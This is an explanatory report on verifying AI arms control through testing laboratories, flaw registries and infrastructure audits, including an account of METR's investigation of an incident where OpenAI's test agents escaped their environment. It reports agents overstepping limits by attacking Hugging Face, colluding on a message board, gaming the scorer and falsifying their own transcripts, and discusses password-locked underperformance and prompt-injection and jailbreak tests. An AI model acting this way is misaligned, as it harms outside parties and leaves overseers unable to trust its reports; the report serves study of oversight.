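# Independent AI testing laboratories, shared vulnerability registries and audits of critical infrastructure as tools of AI arms control

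## What the three institutions are and what each could verify

Arms control covers the limits that states agree to place on making, holding or using a weapon or a dangerous capability. The best-known limits concern nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Researchers and diplomats now discuss similar ones for artificial intelligence, such as a rule that no software may decide by itself to fire a weapon, or a cap on the computing power used to train a model. A state that accepted such a limit would want to know whether its rivals were keeping it too. Three kinds of institution might help it find out: outside laboratories that test AI models, shared registries of known flaws, and security audits of critical infrastructure (systems such as power, water, finance and communications, whose failure would endanger a society). All three already exist in some form, mostly in cybersecurity.

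Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreed rule. It does not have to be perfect. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, borrows the American official Paul Nitze's standard that checks should catch a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the cheater any benefit. How much doubt may remain is a political judgment. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts how, in early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground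 tests.

Confidence-building measures, such as notifications and hotlines, lower suspicion without limiting what anyone may build. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) think it may be too early for AI arms control itself, and suggest that states could use confidence-building measures in the meantime.

Nuclear verification comes in two main forms, and *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026, co-written with James McKeon) observes that AI writers tend not to distinguish them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody within a country diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. In arms control verification, states follow a protocol they have negotiated, and each party judges whether the other complies with the agreement. Testing laboratories, vulnerability registries and infrastructure audits were all developed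 to serve customers, regulators and home governments, and a foreign rival can at best read what they publish.

### Why AI is hard to inspect

Nuclear inspectors measure physical things. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 used a neutron detector to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside but had a different neutron signature. No comparable instrument exists for AI models. A trained model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers, and nobody can tell from the list what the model can do. Researchers have methods for studying the inner workings of models, but *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, rates them as inadequate for proving anything reliably to another party.

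Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. Inspectors can confirm that a state has destroyed a missile by watching the state cut it up, but watching it delete a model's weights doesn't rule out a second copy elsewhere.

The same model can serve both civil and military purposes. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, developers can fine-tune one base model (train it further on narrower material) for uses as different as summarising intelligence and automating cyberattacks, so a rival can infer little about intent from possession of the model. Fujimoto and Benz see a precedent in the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members have never agreed on a formal verification regime. They blame the mix of governments and private firms, the worldwide spread of research skills and the fact that most biological technology has both civil and military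 uses, and they expect military AI to be even harder to verify.

Test results go out of date quickly. Mittelsteadt notes that a state could alter a system's software immediately after the inspectors leave. The owner of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, can improve its performance without changing its weights by giving it better tools, clearer instructions or more time to run. Verification also faces an older problem, the transparency-security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets useful to a rival.

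### The laboratory, the registry and the audit

A third-party evaluator is a non-profit group, company or government institute that tests an AI model and is separate from the model's developer. Its staff run structured tests called evaluations. For example, they might instruct the model to break into a practice computer network and score how far it gets. At a minimum, the developer lets them prompt the model as a customer would. A developer that trusts the evaluator more may also share a version without safeguards, the model's written reasoning or records of its training. The evaluator normally sends its report to the developer first, sometimes to a government, and releases a shorter version to the public.

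All of this depends largely on invitation. In the United States, safety claims still depend on tests that companies run themselves or on outside testers they choose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). The White House framework for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary, as Stanciuc reported in August in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). Choosing a tester is harder between states, because a country with frontier laboratories could go easy on them or use an inspection to spy on competitors. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* therefore recommends Australia, which has no such laboratories, but acknowledges that Beijing would hardly regard an American ally as neutral.

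The registry's terms come from cybersecurity, where a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids. In ordinary software, it may be a missing check on the length of an input. A patch is an update that repairs the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the maker has issued no fix, named for the zero days the maker has had to work on one. Criminals and intelligence services prize zero-days because users have no patch to install.

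In the early years of the field, there was no agreed procedure for someone who found a flaw. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, describes researchers who published flaws at once, makers who denied them, and users who suffered the consequences. Coordinated disclosure followed as a compromise, in which the finder tells the maker first and the public after a fix or a deadline. Lawfare's *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* treats telling the maker as only the first step, after which the maker analyses the flaw, confirms it, and then removes it or reduces the harm.

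A vulnerability registry gives each known flaw an identifier and a description, so that a manufacturer in one country and a hospital in another know they are discussing the same flaw. A non-profit body or a government agency usually runs it. The operator inspects nothing itself and publishes what finders and makers choose to report, which attackers can also read. AI models fit this scheme imperfectly. A flaw in a model may be a way of phrasing a request that gets past its safeguards, rather than a faulty line of code, and retraining the model or adding a filter may make that phrasing work less often without stopping it.

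An audit checks an organisation's systems, records and practices against a stated standard. A power company's auditors work for a regulator or for a firm the company hires. They examine network plans, access logs and records of installed patches, interview staff, and sometimes attempt a break-in with permission. They report their findings to the operator and often to the regulator, usually in confidence because attackers could use the details of a grid's weak points. Audits are less obviously connected to AI arms control than laboratories are. States might agree to keep AI out of certain systems, and checking this would require inspecting those systems. They might also want to show that their grids can withstand attacks that AI makes easier.

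According to Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), the strength of a verification arrangement depends on how many inspection mechanisms it has, how deep the access goes, whether the parties or an independent body carries out inspections, and whether inspections happen automatically or only on request. By these criteria the registry is weak, since it gives no access. The laboratory can have deep access, but only where a developer or a law allows it. The infrastructure audit can be both deep and regular, but the auditors answer to the government of the country they are auditing, which is the party a rival distrusts.

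### Four claims a state might want checked

Suppose one state has promised another not to deploy AI models that can carry out major cyberattacks. The second state might want evidence for four claims. How strong that evidence must be depends on the state being checked, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes in its threat model states that spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks.

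A testing laboratory can show that a model has a dangerous capability more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. If the model breaks into a practice network, it has the capability. If it fails, either it lacks the capability or the testers did not draw it out. More attempts make it less likely that the testers missed a capability. When a model succeeds in a fraction *p* of independent attempts, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a skill that shows up once in a hundred tries, a hundred attempts miss it about 37 percent of the time and three hundred about 5 percent. But this calculation assumes that the model has not been trained to hide the skill. A developer can train a model to fail such tasks unless the request contains a secret password, and then repeating the test without the password proves very little.

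**The deployed model is the tested one.** Mittelsteadt's tool for this is the cryptographic hash, a function that turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, nobody can practically work back from the string to the file, and the smallest change to the file alters the string beyond recognition. (He runs the whole Book of Genesis through a common hash function and gets 64 characters.) Inspectors would store the hash of what they examined and later compare:

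hash(tested file) = hash(deployed file)

Inspectors would keep only the hash, not any secret information. In 2021, Mittelsteadt thought that forging a match might take decades, though he noted that hash functions with reputable backing had turned out to have serious flaws before. An operator could cheat more easily by hashing one file and running another. Mittelsteadt imagines a device inside the system that would hash the code at intervals and broadcast the result, but this helps only if the inspectors can trust the device. A match on the weights also doesn't show which tools the owner has since connected to the model.

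None of the three institutions can verify that no undeclared model exists. A laboratory tests the models it is given, a registry lists flaws in known systems, and auditors visit the sites on their list. Older arms control regimes had the same gap. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, after which IAEA inspectors confirmed the violation, and how defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. For AI, the equivalents would be whistleblowers, spies and the monitoring of computing hardware. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor hardware unilaterally. Even domestically, no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what runs on them, according to The Future Society,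 a policy organisation.

**Operators have repaired known flaws.** The three institutions could work together to verify this claim. The registry lists the flaws, auditors check that operators have installed the patches, and a laboratory repeats the old attack on the repaired model. However, they would not check for flaws that a government has kept off the registry. Repairs also conflict with the second claim, because any change to a model's weights changes its hash. Inspectors who only compare hashes cannot tell a safety fix from a violation, so after each fix either the laboratory tests the model again or the rival faces an untested one.

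| Claim | Testing laboratory | Flaw registry | Infrastructure audit | How a cheater would respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous capability | Main source of evidence, strong only when the test finds something | Slight: an outsider's report may expose a capability that the developer denied | None | Train the model to hold back under test, or submit a weaker one |
| The deployed model is the tested one | Records the hash of the model it tested | None | Compares the hash at the sites on its list | Hash one file and run another; keep the weights and add new tools |
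| No undeclared model exists | None | None | None, short of a lucky find at a declared site | Train and run the model somewhere off the list |
| Operators have repaired known flaws | Repeats the attack after the repair | Supplies the list of flaws | Checks that operators have installed patches | Keep flaws off the list; patch only the sites that inspectors visit |

### Who has proposed what

The UN Scientific Advisory Board names four ways to check AI developers: audits by people, software that leaves records which are hard to falsify, mechanisms in the hardware, and protection for whistleblowers. The board considers it possible, now or soon, to verify among other things whether a developer has followed its declared protocol for safety tests. Following the protocol does not show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, since the protocol itself may be poor. The board places much of its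 hope in computing hardware, but experts' estimates of what this would take ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. The board's brief does not include vulnerability registries or audits of critical infrastructure such as power grids.

CSET's proposals concern weapons. Mittelsteadt proposes a way to check that no AI controls a drone's fire without inspecting all of its software. Many experts had assumed that inspectors would need to see all of it, which no military would allow. Under his proposal, a drone's designers could sort its subsystems into "verification zones", which inspectors may open, and "quarantine zones", which stay shut and which inspectors must assume contain AI. The inspector opens the subsystem that releases weapons, looks for AI in it, and traces where its commands come from. The inspector can certify the drone only if no command can arrive from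 a quarantine zone and all commands lead back to a human. A software checkpoint in front of the weapon would make commands easier to trace. It could also let a navigation AI pass on target coordinates while blocking any order to fire from the same source.

He also suggests a cruder method, looking for AI chips. Ordinary processors can run AI too, usually more slowly, so he treats this as a first pass. He concedes that engineers did not design existing weapons in separable zones, and that opening any part of a weapon creates a cybersecurity risk. Another difficulty is that a trace can identify the human who sent a command, but that person may be approving whatever a machine suggests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance*, a later and broader study, is pessimistic about this whole area and predicts that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices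 such as weapons would face severe political obstacles.

Fujimoto and Benz, both of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, set out a research programme. They argue that present AI commitments rely on each party verifying itself, and that military uses need several parties to carry out verification together, after agreeing which components (weights, code, training data, logs) inspectors may see. They would limit computing power only for military systems, to spare civilian research. Confining the limits to military systems looks hard, because they also describe defence contractors forming partnerships with the companies that build frontier models, and a model trained under civilian rules could be used in a command centre without further training.

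No published proposal appears to join all three institutions for arms control. The literature on laboratories comes from AI safety research, that on registries from software security, and that on infrastructure audits from the regulation of utilities. Writers on AI treaties often use "audit" to mean a visit to a data centre, as in the inspection scheme of *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), and seldom to mean a visit to the control room of a power grid. A commentator named Teng, whom China Daily quoted in June 2026, did list both model safety testing and the protection of critical infrastructure among the areas where rivals could cooperate.

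The closest thing to a combination of the three institutions is an American executive order from 2026. According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that opposes the order as a vehicle for state control, it provides for classified tests to identify the most advanced models, a period of up to 30 days in which firms give the government those models before release, early access for selected partners who protect critical infrastructure, and a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. The order is a domestic measure, and the group's account describes no role for other states and no on-site audits of critical infrastructure.

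## METR's investigation of OpenAI and California's plan to license evaluators

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked another company. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line.) OpenAI then let METR, a non-profit research group that measures what AI agents can do, investigate how the agents had behaved. The case illustrates what an outside evaluator can learn with the developer's cooperation, which a rival state could not count on.

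### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a specified vulnerability to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI began the runs on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the most the models could do. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

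OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. They could install software packages through Artifactory, a program that stores such packages, and do little else outside their own test machines. But Artifactory did not separate its users, so agents noticed each other's activity there, and on the evening of 8 July one of them set up a message board in its storage. The models also exploited a zero-day vulnerability in Artifactory to reach the internet, as OpenAI (2026) later reported. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online. Early the next day the same agent found that a malicious dataset could make Hugging Face's servers reveal unrelated data. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in, and by the afternoon one of them was running its own code on the servers.

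Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort through security data, detected the intrusion. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intruder that spread through several internal clusters over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the credentials. They then tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on their own computers. They found that an AI agent system had carried out the entire attack, but they did not know which model it ran on.

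On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own tests were responsible for the intrusion. Until then, Hugging Face had been unable to tell whose the intruder was, despite having a detailed record of what it did. A government investigating an AI attack from abroad would face the same problem, and might never get a statement like OpenAI's.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI and METR agreed on terms on 29 July. The team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, over three visits, the last on 15 and 16 August.

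For the first visits, OpenAI gave the team about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each transcript records one agent's actions and written reasoning. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader one, which brought the total to about 1,300. It also handed over 1.2 million entries from the message board. The team interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not question the internal model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask the company for data.

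The three-person team had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (fragments of words) long, so it gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI raised the usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR took no fee, but it accepted free credits for this usage and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that OpenAI covered this cost and that the analysis ran on a model from the family that had taken part in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the two attacking models. METR admits that it cannot rule out that the model lied in its analysis. It did catch the agents making mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another made up differences between two datasets.

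The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions. Six concerned the models, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed. OpenAI also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, although its agents continued to compromise its own systems after that. The inquiry did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the quality of the company's own investigation. METR had just published a proposal for such inquiries. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, companies would log incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. The agreement left out three topics from that proposal: whether the incident belonged to a wider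 pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the general scope and terms of the engagement. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR states on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. One noted removal concerns how OpenAI trained and used the internal model.

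The 91-page public version of METR's assessment came out on 26 August. OpenAI published its own 37-page account the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* credits the METR assessment with informing the company's analysis, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

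### What METR found

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that had nearly used up their budgets to run experiments likely to ruin those agents' own tasks. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90 percent of them soon joined it, even though they recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task.

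OpenAI had written in July that the models were trying to get the test solutions, but METR concluded that they were mostly trying to find out how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Many of the tasks are impossible (the ExploitGym paper estimates 30 to 40 percent), and agents given one of these looked for a way to get a failure scored as a success. This matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the solutions better would not have removed the incentive to cheat.

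The agents had also falsified entries in about 7 percent of their own transcripts. The falsifications that METR found were small and obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer, not people. METR thinks it would have seen some intermediate cases if the agents had managed anything more ambitious, but it cannot rule this out. Even small falsifications matter a great deal for arms control, because inspectors have to rely largely on logs to learn what an agent did.

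### The four AI Assurance Levels

Half a year before these events, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how far outsiders can rely on an audit of an AI company. Three METR employees are among the paper's many contributors. At higher levels, auditors get more access and have to take less on trust. The access can include the inner workings of models, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, minutes of its decisions and interviews with staff.

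At AAL-1, the auditors depend heavily on information that the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. The paper describes this level as the best of current practice and recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. At AAL-2, the auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company as a whole. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

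At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors examine the full range of relevant systems and internal processes and make fewer assumptions than at lower levels. AAL-4 is the only level at which they can rule out that the company has deceived them about something important. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

METR investigated one incident rather than conducting an audit, but its inquiry fits roughly between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR received raw reasoning, interviews and extra datasets, which is the sort of access AAL-2 calls for. The inquiry's narrow scope and reliance on OpenAI's word match AAL-1. For example, METR had to accept OpenAI's statements that the transcripts were unredacted and that the internal model was never meant for release. A state checking a rival would need AAL-4, because it would have to assume that the rival might lie.

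The incident also supports the paper's recommendation that auditors look at the whole company and not only at its public products. Most of the attacking agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI had no plan to release, so a rule requiring developers to submit models for testing before release would not have covered it.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the conditions they depend on and to expire automatically when those conditions no longer hold. They suggest periodically reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance in depth, monitoring fast-changing ones automatically, and conducting a new review after any major release or serious incident.

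### California's two laws

OpenAI picked its own investigator and agreed the terms in private. California has started to regulate who may do such work. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which together come close to a licensing system for evaluators, although neither requires developers to hire one.

SB 813 creates a title, "independent verification organization", which the state's Government Operations Agency will award to auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes the framework as voluntary. The law as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or removing an organisation.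 It sets no date for the first designation, although Stan, writing before the signing, described 1 January 2028 as the deadline for certifying verifiers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it is not yet in force and nobody holds the title.

The rules on conflicts of interest allow the company under assessment to pay the assessor, provided the fee is at a reasonable market rate and does not depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether the assessor is operationally and managerially independent of the company and reaches its conclusions free of the company's control. It will have to decide whether a right to redact, like the one OpenAI had, amounts to control. The law lets a designated organisation redact parts of its own annual report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The organisation must describe and justify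 each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

An earlier version of the bill would have given developers a stronger reason to take part. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) would have had the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify models. Courts would then have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it. Developers therefore gain less from being audited, but also have less reason to look for a lenient auditor.

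The compulsory part of the plan is AB 1405, which requires the agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which means an assessment of internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. This definition probably excludes inquiries like METR's and tests of whether a model can break into a power company. Registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while taking part in its audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier draft also barred such jobs for 12 months after the audit, and barred auditors whom the company had employed in the 12 months before it. The legislature replaced these bans with a general rule against interests that would impair independence. This is weaker than what Brundage and colleagues recommend,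 which is cooling-off periods in both directions.

OpenAI supported both bills and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that California would be setting its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still being developed.

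### Separating payment from selection

SB 813 still lets a developer choose and pay its assessor. An assessor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if no single fee depends on the result. To address this, the Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would assign auditors to companies that opted in. Those companies would pay fees to support a set of accredited auditors. An auditor could then report a serious fault without worrying that the developer would take its business elsewhere. The federation compares this with the auditing of public companies, whose auditors answer to an independent board under government oversight.

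| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Can the developer decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's inquiry | OpenAI | METR took no fee; OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in credits | Yes |
| SB 813 | The developer | Usually the developer, at market rates | Yes |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Companies that opt in, through fees | Yes, by staying out |

The federation would leave the testing to private auditors partly because it expects recent Supreme Court decisions to erode the independence of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would be under direct government oversight, so political pressure could still affect its choice of auditors. An American clearinghouse might convince Americans that an audit of OpenAI was fair, but the Chinese government would have little reason to see the clearinghouse as independent of the US government.

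### What 300 failures prove

Neither California's rules nor the clearinghouse would change what a test can show. Suppose that an evaluator with no conflicts of interest gives a model 300 independent attempts at breaking into a practice network, and every attempt fails. The evaluator can ask how high the true success rate per attempt, *p*, could be before such a clean result became surprising. The usual threshold for surprise is a 5 percent chance:

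(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 1 percent. (Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.)

At a success rate of 1 percent, 1,000 attempts should produce about ten successes, and the chance of none is below one in ten thousand. To support an estimate of only one success per 1,000 attempts, the evaluator would need to see about 3,000 attempts in a row fail. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a single experiment, and at 1 percent, 10,000 agents making one attempt each would be expected to succeed about 100 times.

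The true rate could of course be far below the bound, or zero. The test cannot tell these cases apart.

The bound also depends on the quality of the tasks. If 35 percent of the 300 attempts had been at impossible tasks, which is within the range that ExploitGym estimates, those failures would not be evidence about the model's ability. The remaining 195 attempts would give a bound of about 1.5 percent. Errors can also overstate a model's ability. METR reports that the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything, and that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted them.

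A bound calculated from running each agent alone also assumes that attempts are independent, so it does not apply to agents that share what they learn. At Hugging Face, one agent found the way in, a second reproduced it and posted the method, and hundreds more built on it. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

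If testers prompt the model weakly, the bound doesn't apply to what an attacker could get it to do. Suppose the testers give the model one line of instructions and no tools, and it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. An attacker gives the same model a debugger, a detailed plan and several days, and it succeeds once in five. The 300 failures are evidence only about the success rate under the testers' setup. This is why OpenAI turned off its filters for ExploitGym. With the filters on, it would have measured how well they worked rather than how well the model could hack.

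The bound also doesn't hold if a model underperforms on purpose, because repeating a test protects only against bad luck. Better prompting may not help either. The agents in the July incident were trying to raise their scores, but they spent days working out what the scorer would look at, and a model that can do that could presumably also work out when failing would benefit it. Evaluators with access to a model's training records and inner workings might be able to detect deliberate underperformance, which is one reason for them to have more than the ability to send it prompts.

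### Objections to relying on outside evaluators

Critics of METR's inquiry have focused on its dependence on OpenAI. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has in US plane crash investigations, and suggested that the law should require this for incidents above a certain severity. METR concedes that its work relies on good relations with companies, and that worry about discouraging them from inviting outsiders again affected its judgment calls in drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

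In METR's defence, it published much that OpenAI might have preferred to keep quiet, contradicted the company on the motive, and disclosed the terms of the deal so that readers could discount its findings accordingly. In October 2026 it also reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. This is decent evidence that METR will publish bad news about a company that lets it in, but METR can't investigate a company that refuses access. The clearinghouse would stop developers from choosing their auditor, but they could still stay out. Only compulsory access, as the reader suggested, would deal with refusal, and SB 813 expressly declines to require it. Government institutes can pay their staff without favours from developers, but a rival has its own reasons to distrust them.

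The Business Software Alliance's complaint about unfinished standards is part of a broader concern that the science of evaluation is too young for anyone to license evaluators. METR's experience gives this some support. Its team revised the report substantially after each new batch of data, and believes that a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors its analysis agents made. To keep the licensing criteria open to change, California requires the agency to review them regularly, align them with existing audit standards where practicable, and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Some findings also depend less on a mature science than others. Investigators can establish that some 700 agents attacked Hugging Face without a refined theory of evaluation, but they would need one to certify that a model is safe,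 which is the sort of assurance a treaty partner would most want.

Extensive access also does not guarantee complete evidence. METR had six days on the premises and 1,300 transcripts, but the first 285 transcripts turned out to be an incomplete selection. To its credit, METR checked the final set by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant activity. This is a good way to catch an accidental gap, but it is less useful against a deliberate one, because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, and someone who wanted to hide an agent could have removed it from both.

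OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's log. METR used Hugging Face's account to support one date, the day the agents lost access, and did not attempt a full comparison with OpenAI's records. An inspector who expected to be deceived would want to compare the two sets of records event by event, which would be possible only if the victim had kept its own.

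## Government laboratories that test a rival's models

METR could investigate OpenAI only because OpenAI gave it access, but governments can test some of a rival's models without permission. Several leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their models, so a rival state's laboratory can download them and run whatever tests it likes. The United States has done this repeatedly since 2025, and the United Kingdom has begun to publish similar tests. These tests come closer than anything else in AI to one state inspecting another's work, although nobody designed them to verify an agreement.

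The American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department set up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was formerly the US AI Safety Institute, and by October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its reports on Chinese models carry the name CAISI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says it has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023.

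### What the tests of Chinese models found

CAISI began with DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had become popular worldwide early in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published that September, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks). The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best. One American model performed similarly to V3.1 and cost 35 percent less.

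The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In one test, CAISI planted malicious instructions to see whether an agent would abandon its user's task and follow them. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely to do so than agents running on American frontier models. With a common jailbreak (a way of phrasing a request to get past a model's safeguards), R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models echoed inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

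Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and found it only modestly better than V3.1. But it scored 93.1 percent on problems from a Stanford mathematics competition, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Its answers matched about 26 percent of the party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese and 7 percent when in English.

In May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. To get a figure like this, it borrows a method from exam marking called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

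pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the record of passes and failures. It puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI found that the first American model to perform like V4 Pro was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

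The eight-month lag is an average of very uneven results. V4 Pro scored 90 percent on graduate-level science questions, compared with 96 for GPT-5.5, and the two scored about the same on one of the three mathematics tests. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI weights five subject areas equally, and giving mathematics most of the weight would produce a much shorter lag from the same results.

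CAISI next tested GLM-5.2, the model from the Beijing company Z.ai that Hugging Face's staff used to analyse the July attack. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. It also did better on security than earlier Chinese models, and none of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it. However, it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

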